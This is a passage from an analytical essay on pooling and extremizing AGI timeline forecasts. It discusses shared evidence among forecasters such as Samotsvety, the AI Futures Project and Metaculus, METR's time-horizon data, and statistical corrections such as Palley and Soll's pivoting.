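Even this wouldn't rule out extremizing. Suppose every forecaster in a pool copies one of ten people, whose private evidence is independent and equally informative. If the evidence adds up as in the Gaussian model, the best factor for moving the average away from the shared baseline is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the pool that copy each person. The factor is 10 if the pool divides evenly among the ten people, and 3.6 if half the pool copies one person and the rest divide evenly among the other nine. It comes close to 1 only if nearly everyone copies the same person or the ten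 people share most of their evidence. A pooler can therefore learn more from Clarke's clusters than from the small number of names.

People can also defer without noticing. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post argued that someone who accepts a technical argument for early AGI is often trusting the person who made it, and that the argument may have reached them only because others had already selected it. Some forecasters try to limit such cascades by publishing a number close to what they would think without deferring to anyone. A pool can easily mix these forecasts with ones that include deference, and readers can't tell them apart from the numbers alone.

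### Teams that read the same report

In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, published pooled forecasts from 11 of its members. Most had at least read Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. For each question, it dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, without extremizing. Not extremizing was sensible because the group worked much like a superforecaster team.

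The members still disagreed widely. Their pooled probability of AGI within 20 years was 32%, but individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 70%. Their forecasts of an AI takeover by 2100 ranged even more widely, from 3% to 91.5%, although Carlsmith wrote mainly about the danger of advanced AI and the discussions may therefore have done more to align their views on danger than on dates. Fitting the Gaussian model to these forecasts would suggest that the members had little information in common, which is hard to believe of people who had spent weeks on the same report.

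In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts into teams for four months to explain their reasoning to one another, and recorded how their forecasts changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of AI specialists rose by 35%. Only nine of these specialists gave a date, so one or two people changing their minds could account for the increase. Still, exchanging evidence doesn't reliably bring forecasts closer together.

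### Compute models, from brains to revenue

The model in Clarke's first cluster is Cotra's biological anchors, published in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such software using biological anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and all the computation that went into evolving that brain. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra weighted the anchors and then projected when someone could afford each amount, given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending. The resulting median was 2052.

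In a 2023 review of ten forecasts, Epoch AI, a research institute, separated explicit models from personal and group judgments. It classed Cotra's forecast, with a median of 2040, as a judgment, but she had derived it from her explicit model with updated assumptions. Karnofsky, whose median was 2060, drew on several of the models, including hers. Epoch's staff then pooled both forecasts with those of Metaculus, Samotsvety and a survey of AI researchers, weighting each by how much they trusted it.

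Cotra received 17% of the weight and Karnofsky 12%. If the forecasters had shared no evidence, the five weighted forecasts would have counted as 3.8 equally weighted ones, by the rule for squared shares. Treating Cotra and Karnofsky as a single source reduces this to 3.3. That overstates their overlap, since their medians were twenty years apart, but Metaculus users and Samotsvety members could also have used Cotra's model.

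At least one team in the 2022 tournament also relied on overlapping evidence. Hadshar quotes the team's three reasons for expecting AI sooner: Cotra had moved her forecast earlier, Karnofsky had published "very thoughtful numbers", and the Metaculus dates had moved closer. The team valued Karnofsky's numbers because they combined several approaches, including Cotra's biological anchors model. Anyone who treated Cotra and Karnofsky as independent sources therefore counted part of her model twice.

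Forecasters who use the same model can still reach different answers, however. The Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with superforecasters' estimates for some of the inputs but kept her estimates of the required computation. The probability that this computation would be attainable by 2050 was about 20%, compared with about 46% for Cotra. In Epoch's review, it was unclear whether forecasters who disagreed with a model had rejected its method or only its inputs.

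A prominent compute-based model published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group calls this milestone the Automated Coder. The model projects effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for software improvements. Unlike earlier models that start from the brain, it estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires by extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives engineers, or the revenue of the leading AI company.

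The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo, who leads the project, somewhat more confident. The three dates deserve less weight than three independent forecasts would, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose their parameters. The forecasters acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them.

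A simpler version of the model shows how deference gets into a forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that they would be 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrived. In the model, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to his colleague Eli Lifland and to another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. This moves the Automated Coder's arrival from late 2027 to about May 2028. A pool that includes all three forecasters would count Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions once directly and again through Kokotajlo.

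### METR's time horizons

Perhaps the most influential trend chart in 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It shows each system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other famous charts of an approaching AI takeoff often use the same concept and data.

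The AI Futures Project clearly relied on the chart in the spring and didn't just cite it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the series the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting the automation of coding. Several changes in that update, including a shorter doubling time, came from METR's data. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had also judged progress by this series. It had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, so he concluded that progress was about 50% faster.

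Anthropic relied on the time-horizon trend for at least one forecast. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. If this continued, it said, AI systems could in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks. The UK AI Security Institute gave a similar doubling time for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). But the institute also tests AI systems on cyber tasks, so it would have had evidence of rapid progress without METR.

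The chart's influence on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is harder to trace, because the experts' median date for AGI, 2050, doesn't show what each person relied on. A median that late suggests most of them didn't simply extend METR's trend to AGI, even if they all knew about it.

How much forecasters rely on a given kind of evidence can also change within months. By August, the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to how much AI speeds up engineers than to time horizons, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. A pooler who had estimated the overlap in evidence from the spring forecasts would have needed to revise that estimate by then.

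### The same material, different conclusions

According to the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, people can make different predictions from the same material because they interpret it through different categories and models. Forecasters who have read the same things therefore may not share the same information. The partial-information framework covers people who use different parts of the material, but not people who disagree about how to interpret the same part.

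The distinction can matter more than any plausible choice of d. Suppose two forecasters read the same report, which contains a benchmark trend and a survey of engineers. Everything else they know supports a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and after reading the report they forecast 43% and 33%. The table gives two explanations.

| What the forecasters did | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Sensible pool |
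|---|---|---|---|
| Used different findings | Trend multiplies the odds by 3 | Survey multiplies the odds by 2 | 60% |
| Disagreed about one finding | Trend multiplies the odds by 3 | Trend multiplies the odds by 2 | 38% |

In the first row, each forecaster missed a finding that the other used. If the two findings are conditionally independent, the pooler should multiply the odds by both 3 and 2. In the second row, there is no missed evidence to add, and unless the pooler knows whose reading of the trend is better, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable compromise. The reading lists and the forecasts are the same in both rows.

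AGI forecasters seem both to interpret shared evidence differently and to draw on different evidence. The AI Futures Project notes that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially time horizons should grow, which can lead to vastly different predictions. These people are extrapolating the same trend. Naam also uses data on how OpenAI and Google employ AI internally. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His forecast therefore draws on partly different evidence from one based on METR's chart, even though he knows the chart well.

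Comparing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts helps show how much forecasters can differ because of interpretation alone. They work on the same team and publish a joint model, yet in April their medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. When a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their forecasts of more advanced AI hadn't converged either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

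Private evidence is unlikely to explain much of the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. More likely, they differ in how much they trust their model. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data, while Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. A plain average of their forecasts is therefore more appropriate than an extremized one.

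### Why the dates run from 2028 to 2050

AGI forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, is at the early end, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports his most recent estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the latest dates. The AI Futures Project's figures are from November, and Metaculus's are from its question list in July.

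| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
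| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Definitions account for some of the differences. On Metaculus, a stricter definition moves the median by four years. The effect was larger among superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Their median for "advanced AI", which had to pass four specific tests, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when it was defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. But definitions can't easily explain the gap between the first and last rows of the table, since both milestones require AI to do nearly every kind of non-physical professional work.

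The forecasts in those two rows are also conditional on different assumptions. The institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Their forecasts therefore imply a probability of about 40% by 2050, and an unconditional median later than that. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so its unconditional dates would be later too. The institute also surveyed its panel in April and May, about six months before the AI Futures Project made the forecast in the table, and a lot of evidence appeared in between.

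Some of the spread is probably noise. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among all the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years and the different wording may explain part of the gaps, but Hadshar describes the forecasters' views as apparently inconsistent.

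Nobody can say precisely how much of the twenty-year range comes from definitions, conditions, timing, noise and private evidence. The first four could make forecasts differ by many years even if everyone had the same information, so the width of the range is poor evidence that forecasters share little information.

### Private evidence from AI companies

Much of the private evidence about AGI is inside AI companies. Anthropic let METR examine some of its own in autumn 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed staff and saw confidential research and the performance of unreleased models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives their main estimates: benchmark capabilities had been improving 1.9 times as fast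 since October 2025 as before, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Most of the evidence behind these estimates remains private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

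The conclusions alone moved some forecasts by years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying his median for a superhuman AI researcher had gone from about 2030 to 2027. All the AI Futures forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest single source behind their forecasts. So before November, people inside Anthropic probably had evidence that a well-informed outsider would have considered very important.

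METR's conclusions became shared evidence once it published its report, even though hardly anyone could check them. If ten forecasters now move their dates forward because of the report, the pooler has ten reactions to one investigation, and extremizing those forecasts away from 50% would overcount METR's judgment.

Some forecasters learned more from the report than others. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor updates, because people with inside information had already been saying publicly that what they knew pointed to rapid progress. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders can thus learn part of a company's private evidence from what its employees say, but how much they learn depends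 on how much they trust those employees.

Forecasters who have access to private evidence can still be unsure what it means. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to put it together. Members of the AI Futures Project also responded differently to unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which had tested AI systems' judgment about which research ideas to pursue. Lifland raised two of his parameters slightly, while Kokotajlo kept his because they were already about as high or higher. The results were shared within the team but unavailable to outsiders, so they give no reason to extremize the team's own average.

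Forecasts by company leaders are a less direct guide to private evidence. In December 2025, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. He presumably knows about unpublished work at Google, but Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents, which outsiders can also observe. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

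### Panels, platforms and insiders

Overlap is probably highest in small teams that build a model or discuss a report together, such as the AI Futures Project and Samotsvety. A panel of experts and superforecasters from different fields may share less evidence, at least until its members read one another's explanations. Overlap would probably be lowest in a pool with one well-informed person from each of several AI companies, although their evidence would still be correlated if the companies use similar methods.

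The people closest to the subject also form what Mother Jones calls a "small world". Cotra now works at METR, and her husband, Christiano, sits on OpenAI's board. Both were among the people Clarke's respondents deferred to most in 2022, and both now have ties to organizations with access to unpublished evidence. Their published forecasts can convey that evidence to many people who cannot see it themselves.

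It is harder to estimate how much evidence Metaculus forecasters share. Lifland, who helped found Samotsvety, guessed in 2022 that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done work comparable to reading Carlsmith's report. Forecasters who haven't read the same reports can't have the details in common, but reading less doesn't give them private evidence. A casual forecaster may know only the headlines and the Community Prediction, which nearly everyone else in the pool also knows.

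A large platform may also include a few insiders, but its median reflects little of what they know. Suppose 20 of 1,800 forecasters work at AI companies and raise their probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 60% after seeing unpublished results. The median will hardly change, because these insiders make up only about 1% of the crowd. Extremizing the median won't recover their evidence either, because the median would be about as far from the baseline without them.

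## What does extremizing do to a whole distribution of AGI dates?

The simplest way to extremize a whole curve of AGI dates is to apply the formula to each deadline separately. If the baseline is 50%, the median date doesn't move, because its log-odds are zero. Probabilities below 50% fall and those above 50% rise. The distribution therefore narrows around its median, making both very early and very late arrival less likely.

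### A narrower curve with the same median

In late October 2026, the Metaculus question about the first general AI system had a median of 8 November 2030. The other two dates in the table are its quartiles.

| AGI by | Pooled forecast | Extremized from 50%, d = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 13% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 87% |

The chance that AGI arrives between the first and last of these dates rises from 50% to 74%. The new quartiles are the dates at which the original curve was at about 35% and 65%. Interpolating between the published points puts them in spring 2029 and in 2034, so the middle half of the distribution shrinks from eight and a half years to about five. Most of the narrowing is on the late side, where the curve is more spread out.

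Extremizing shrinks the far tails by the largest proportion. With d = 1.73, a 5% chance of AGI by some early deadline becomes 0.6%. In the late tail, an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199, which the same factor would reduce to 0.09%. This tail includes the possibility that AGI never arrives. A forecaster may have different reasons for doubting that AGI is possible and for doubting that it will come in the 2040s, but the formula reduces both doubts together.

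The left side of the curve matters most to someone planning for early AGI. Suppose a government can spend $20 million now on a precaution that would save $100 million if AGI arrived by March 2028 and would otherwise be useless. The precaution is worth its price if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. The pooled forecast of 25% justifies it, but the extremized forecast of 13% doesn't, even though both curves have the same median.

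This question's recent history is a reason to be careful about narrowing the curve. At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. On that curve, AGI by November 2030 had a chance of roughly 35%, which extremizing would have cut to about 26%. A year later the crowd put that chance at 50%. This doesn't prove that extremizing would have been a mistake, since the question is still open and the crowd may be wrong now. But the median had been April 2030 in early 2025, so within two years it moved three years later and then most of the way back. Shifts this large make it hard to be confident in a distribution whose middle half spans only five years.

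### One pool, three baselines

Extremizing from another baseline can move the median as well as narrow the curve. Epoch AI's 2023 review is a good historical example because it contains a pool of judgments and several models that could serve as baselines. Epoch's staff fitted a smooth curve to each of the five judgment-based forecasts, then took a weighted geometric mean of the odds at each date. In the pooled forecast, the chance of AGI or transformative AI was 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, with a median of 2045.

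The two models Epoch's staff trusted most were Cotra's biological anchors, which projects when training compute will be sufficient, and Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors. Davidson treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and estimates the chance that the next ones succeed. His model uses the inputs to research, such as researchers' time and computing power, but not what AI systems can already do. The table shows Epoch's pool extremized with d = 1.73, with each model's own probabilities in brackets.

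| Baseline | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool without extremizing | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| 50% at every date | 13% | 62% | 97% |
| Biological anchors (8%, 47%, 78%) | 47% | 64% | 93% |
| Semi-informative priors (6%, 11%, 20%) | 53% | 88% | 99% |

Extremizing can halve or double the chance of AGI by 2030, depending on the baseline. Using either model as the baseline produces a probability by 2030 far above all five forecasts in the pool, none of which exceeded 29%. Extremizing from 50% gives 13% by 2030, close to the lowest of the five forecasts, and 97% by 2100, equal to the highest.

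Extremizing also moves the median. At the pool's median date, 2045, the pool's log-odds are zero, so the adjusted probability is above 50% if the baseline gives less than 50% by then. Both models give less than 50% by 2045, so the median moves earlier, to the 2030s with biological anchors as the baseline and to before 2030 with semi-informative priors.

Epoch gives some support for using models as baselines, since it describes them as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming". But neither model has been shown to represent what these forecasters' shared evidence supported. Epoch thought most of the judgments probably relied on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs. All five forecasts could have used that progress, but Davidson deliberately left it out of his model, so extremizing from his 6% would overcount it. Biological anchors includes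 more of the relevant trends, but Cotra had already moved her own forecast earlier than her original model's, so that model may leave out shared evidence too.

### When the adjusted curve falls

A baseline that changes from year to year can also produce an impossible result. The probability that AGI has arrived by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it has arrived by 2030, but the formula does not guarantee this. At each deadline it gives

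new log-odds = d × pool's log-odds − (d−1) × baseline's log-odds

The baseline enters with a minus sign, so a steep rise in the baseline pulls the adjusted curve down. If a pooler used d = 3 on Epoch's pool, with biological anchors as the baseline, the adjusted probability of AGI would be 83% by 2030 and 75% by 2050. That implies a probability of −8% that AGI arrives between those dates.

To avoid this, the pool's log-odds must rise by at least (d−1)/d times as much as the baseline's over every interval. That fraction is 42% for d = 1.73 and 67% for d = 3. Between 2030 and 2050, the log-odds of Epoch's pool rise by 1.38 and those of biological anchors by 2.32, a ratio of 59%, which is enough for d = 1.73 but not for d = 3. A flatter pool can fall short even at d = 1.73. If the pool had matched Karnofsky's forecast, with 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050, extremizing by 1.73 would have given 45%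 by 2030 and 42% by 2050.

Checking the adjusted curve at three dates can miss a dip between them. Biological anchors rises from 8% by 2030 to 10% in 2031, so Epoch's pool would have to gain about two percentage points that year to keep the adjusted curve from falling. The pool gains an average of 1.6 points a year from 2030 to 2050, but the published figures are too coarse to show whether it gains enough in 2031.

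When the curve dips, the pooler can treat that as a sign that d is too high for that baseline, or adjust something other than the cumulative probabilities. Either is better than holding the curve level until it starts to rise again, because a level stretch means that AGI can't arrive in those years, which nobody in the pool believes.

### Deadlines, hazards and periods

One alternative is to extremize the yearly hazard, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Any set of hazards between 0% and 100% produces a curve that never falls. But extremizing hazards away from 50% makes no sense, because almost any event is unlikely within a short enough interval, so the result depends on whether the pooler divides time into years or decades. Epoch's pool implies an average hazard of about 2.7% a year between 2030 and 2050. With d = 1.73, that becomes 0.2%, and the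 chance of AGI over those twenty years, if it hasn't arrived by 2030, falls from 43% to 4%. Treating the twenty years as a single interval lowers it only to 37%.

Extremizing hazards works better with a model as the baseline. The pooler can take the ratio of the pool's hazard to the model's, raise it to the power d and multiply the model's hazard by the result. The same method works for the probability that AGI arrives in each period, provided the pooler rescales the new probabilities to add up to 100%. The next table applies d = 1.73 to Epoch's pool in these ways, using four periods: up to 2030, 2031–2050, 2051–2100 and later. Each cell gives the probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

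| What the pooler adjusts | Biological anchors as baseline | Semi-informative priors as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by each deadline | 47%, 64%, 93% | 53%, 88%, 99% |
| Hazard in each period | 51%, 72%, 95% | 59%, 98%, over 99.9% |
| Probability of arrival in each period | 46%, 69%, 94% | 26%, 71%, 99% |

The choice of scale makes a moderate difference with biological anchors. With Davidson's model, the chance of AGI by 2030 ranges from 26% to 59% depending on the scale. His model puts 80% on dates after 2100, while the pool puts only 12% there. Adjusting the periods moves nearly all of that 12% to earlier dates, but much of it goes to 2031–2050, where the ratio of the pool's probability to the model's is highest.

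Adjusting the probability of each period has the best theoretical support. By Bayes' rule, evidence about the date multiplies the probability of each possible date by the likelihood of that evidence if AGI arrived then. If forecasters' private evidence is independent given the date, their likelihoods for each date can therefore be multiplied together. Adjusting each period also keeps its probability positive, so the cumulative curve can't fall.

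Dates that have already passed cause another inconsistency. In late October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI on Metaculus was 23 September, so more than a quarter of the probability was on past dates. Those dates were impossible unless a qualifying system existed and people had yet to recognize it. Removing them and then extremizing away from 50% gives a median in about autumn 2028, while extremizing first gives early 2028. Someone who extremizes a curve should remove the past dates first, because otherwise the result depends on probability that nobody should still assign.

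### Moving the date itself

A pooler could also extremize the date directly. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, developed a method for estimates of quantities such as economic growth. A probability has natural extremes at 0% and 100%, but a quantity may have none, so it isn't obvious which way to push the average. They push it away from the least confident forecast, which is the quantity's prior mean. To do this, they apply a formula of the same form as Neyman and Roughgarden's to a weighted average of the forecasts. If the prior mean were 2060 and the weighted average 2050, a factor of 1.3 would move the pooled date to 2047. Unlike Neyman and Roughgarden, Satopää and Ungar estimate the forecasters' weights, the prior mean and d together from past questions with known outcomes, choosing the values that minimize the average squared error.

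They tested the method on simulated forecasts from five people. When the five had no information in common, the best factor was 5.01, and extremizing reduced the squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20, almost the lowest possible. When much of their information overlapped, the best factor was 1.30 and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, while an ideal pool would have reached 0.68. One of the five had only the shared information, so the ideal pool could add up the other four forecasts and subtract that person's forecast three times to count the shared information only once, which a single factor applied to a weighted average can't do.

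Satopää and Ungar found a similar but smaller difference in data on the strength of concrete. Their forecasters were regression models that used different sets of ingredients as inputs. For two models with no inputs in common, the best factor was 1.70, and extremizing cut the squared error by about 15%. For two models that shared half their inputs, the best factor was 1.44, and the error fell by about 4%. The exact factors apply only to the simulated data and the concrete data.

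The method is hard to apply to AGI because it needs resolved questions to estimate how much to extremize and in which direction, and there are none about AGI's arrival. Also, if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, its mean arrival date is undefined. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem has the same problem, because it requires a quantity with a finite variance.

Using medians avoids the undefined mean but can give absurd dates. With the biological anchors median of 2052 as the baseline, extremizing with d = 1.73 moves Epoch's median from 2045 to 2040. The median of Davidson's model is later than 2100, and using it as the baseline with the same d moves Epoch's median to before 2005.

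### Centre and spread

Satopää and Ungar's method moves the centre of the forecast, while pushing the probability for each deadline away from 50% changes only the spread. Combining private evidence usually requires changing both. Suppose the shared evidence supports a bell curve centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years. Three forecasters then each receive independent private evidence of equal strength, which moves each forecaster's curve to a centre of 2050 and narrows its standard deviation to 14 years.

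| Forecast | Centre | Standard deviation | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence alone | 2060 | 20 years | 11% |
| Each forecaster | 2050 | 14 years | 14% |
| Each forecaster's curve, only narrowed | 2050 | 10 years | 7% |
| All the evidence combined | 2045 | 10 years | 16% |

All three pieces of private evidence point to an earlier date, so together they move the centre further from 2060 and reduce the uncertainty. These two effects nearly cancel out for the probability of AGI by 2035, and the correct figure is slightly higher than the forecasters' 14%. Only narrowing the curve would halve that probability. Narrowing alone would be right if the private evidence had left the centre at 2060.

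Using the shared evidence as the baseline for the 2035 deadline also gives the wrong answer. Tripling the distance from 11% in log-odds gives 26%, but the correct probability is 16%. The formula assumes that the three pieces of private evidence are independent given whether AGI arrives by 2035. They are still correlated, because all three are evidence about the exact date, which remains uncertain. The same problem arises with the coin of unknown bias, and it affects any pooler who treats each deadline as a separate yes-or-no question.

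### Spread that comes from definitions

Differences in what forecasters are predicting also widen a pooled distribution, and Epoch AI warned of these differences in its review. For example, Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, while Cotra forecast transformative AI.

The Metaculus crowd gave weakly general AI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029 and general AI roughly 40%. Suppose a survey asked only about "AGI", and half the respondents had the first definition in mind and half the second. If they all agreed with the Metaculus forecasts, the geometric mean of their odds would correspond to a probability of 59%, and extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 would raise it to 65%. That is further from the 40% forecast for the stricter definition and still below the 75% forecast for the looser one. The respondents have no hidden evidence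 for extremizing to recover, so the pooler should separate the forecasts by definition before deciding whether to extremize.

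## How can a pool be corrected for evidence that everyone has seen?

Forecasts don't show which evidence the forecasters share, even when they agree on a definition of AGI. Several researchers have addressed this by asking each forecaster a second question. The answers help the pooler count shared evidence only once, instead of applying one extremizing factor to everything the forecasters know.

### Asking what everyone knows

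The most direct approach is to ask people what they think the whole group knows. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman 2002; journal version 2004) tested this with Stanford students. In each round, the researchers picked one of ten states, A to J, at random and filled an urn with three balls for the true state and one for each of the others. Each player saw two or three balls drawn in private, and most also saw one or two public draws. Drawing a ball marked H triples the odds of state H against any other state.

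Players then divided 100 tickets among the states twice. The first time, they bet on the true state, and the payments rewarded them for betting according to their beliefs. The second time, they tried to match another player's bets. Their private draws don't help them do this, so the best strategy is to bet on what the public draws suggest.

Chen and colleagues corrected the pool by dividing each player's first set of probabilities by the second, which should leave only the private evidence. They then adjusted for players' attitudes to risk and multiplied the results together. A variant also multiplies the public evidence back in once. For a yes-or-no question and risk-neutral players, that variant is the shared-evidence formula, which adds every forecaster's private evidence to the baseline.

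The table gives each pool's distance from the forecast of someone who saw all the draws. Lower scores are better, and a score of 100% is no better than giving every state the same probability.

| Public draws | Uncorrected pool | Corrected with players' reports | Corrected with the true public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by everyone | 157% | 62% | 21% |
| Two, seen by everyone (repeat) | 205% | 56% | 18% |
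| One, seen by everyone | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| One, seen by half the players | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Two different draws, one seen by each player | 58% | 66% | 31% |

The uncorrected pool multiplies the players' probabilities, which amounts to extremizing by the number of players. In five earlier sessions with no public draws, this worked very well, scoring 14% to 28%. But when everyone saw the same one or two draws, the pool became worse than useless. With eleven players, it could count a single public ball eleven times, favouring the state that ball suggested by a factor of about 177,000 instead of 3.

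The players' reports improved the pool in four of the five sessions. They made it worse in the other, possibly because players couldn't tell which public draw their partner had seen. Using the true public evidence helped much more, but part of that advantage comes from multiplying that evidence back in, which the version using players' reports didn't do.

The players' task was easy because the screen labelled each draw as public or private. An AGI forecaster, by contrast, has to remember where an idea came from and guess who else has come across it.

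### Pivoting away from the shared part

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average estimate of everyone else. This way, people don't have to sort their evidence into shared and private. Shared evidence affects the guesses more than the estimates, because people know that others have it too, so the gap between the average estimate and the average guess shows which way the private evidence points.

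Suppose a large crowd estimates how often a bent coin lands heads, and the true rate is 70%. Everyone has seen the same 20 flips, of which only eight were heads, and each person has also seen ten flips that no one else saw. They have no other evidence.

1. Each person combines their 30 flips. The private flips are 70% heads on average, so the average estimate is (8 + 7)/30, or 50%.
2. Each person guesses the others' average. They know that the others saw the same eight heads in 20, and expect the others' private flips to match their own estimate of the coin. The average guess is (8 + 5)/30, or 43.3%.
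3. The pooler moves the average estimate away from the average guess by some multiple of the 6.7-point gap.

| Pool | Multiple of the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 50% |
| Minimal pivot | 1 | 56.7% |
| Neutral pivot | 2 | 63.3% |
| Pivot with the weight of private evidence known | 3 | 70% |

The right multiple is 3 because private flips make up a third of each person's evidence. People who pool forecasts rarely know that fraction, so Palley and Soll suggest the minimal pivot, the smallest correction their model allows. Extremizing away from 50% would not have changed this pool.

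Pivoting is a form of extremizing that moves the average away from the forecast supported by the shared evidence alone. The shared flips support 40%, and the minimal pivot multiplies the average's distance from 40% by 1.67. The ideal factor is 3. It would be higher if private flips made up less of each person's evidence, because the average would then dilute them more. High overlap is therefore a reason to use a low factor when extremizing from 50%, but not when extremizing from a baseline that already includes the shared evidence.

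In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposed doubling the minimal correction, a method he called the neutral pivot. He proved that in a large crowd, doubling is the largest multiple that can't do worse than the plain average, regardless of how many people have private evidence or how strong it is. The proof assumes that people make the best use of what they know. On twelve existing datasets, the neutral pivot beat the plain average every time, and it had the smallest error of seven methods on eight of the datasets.

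Most of those data sets consisted of questions on topics such as trivia, grocery prices and the calories in pictured food. The only questions about future events concerned college basketball, where the neutral pivot cut the typical error only from 0.436 to 0.423 in one round and from 0.434 to 0.431 in another. Gains were also small in a coin experiment in which everyone with extra evidence had seen the same extra flips. AGI forecasters who all hear about the same unpublished results from one company would be in much the same position.

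Palley and Soll also report systematic mistakes in their simple coin experiment. Participants' own estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot therefore helped most with nearly fair coins and less with very biased ones. Pivoting can also give impossible probabilities. If AGI forecasters averaged 5% and guessed that the others averaged 12%, the minimal pivot would give −2%.

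### Finding the baseline from the guesses

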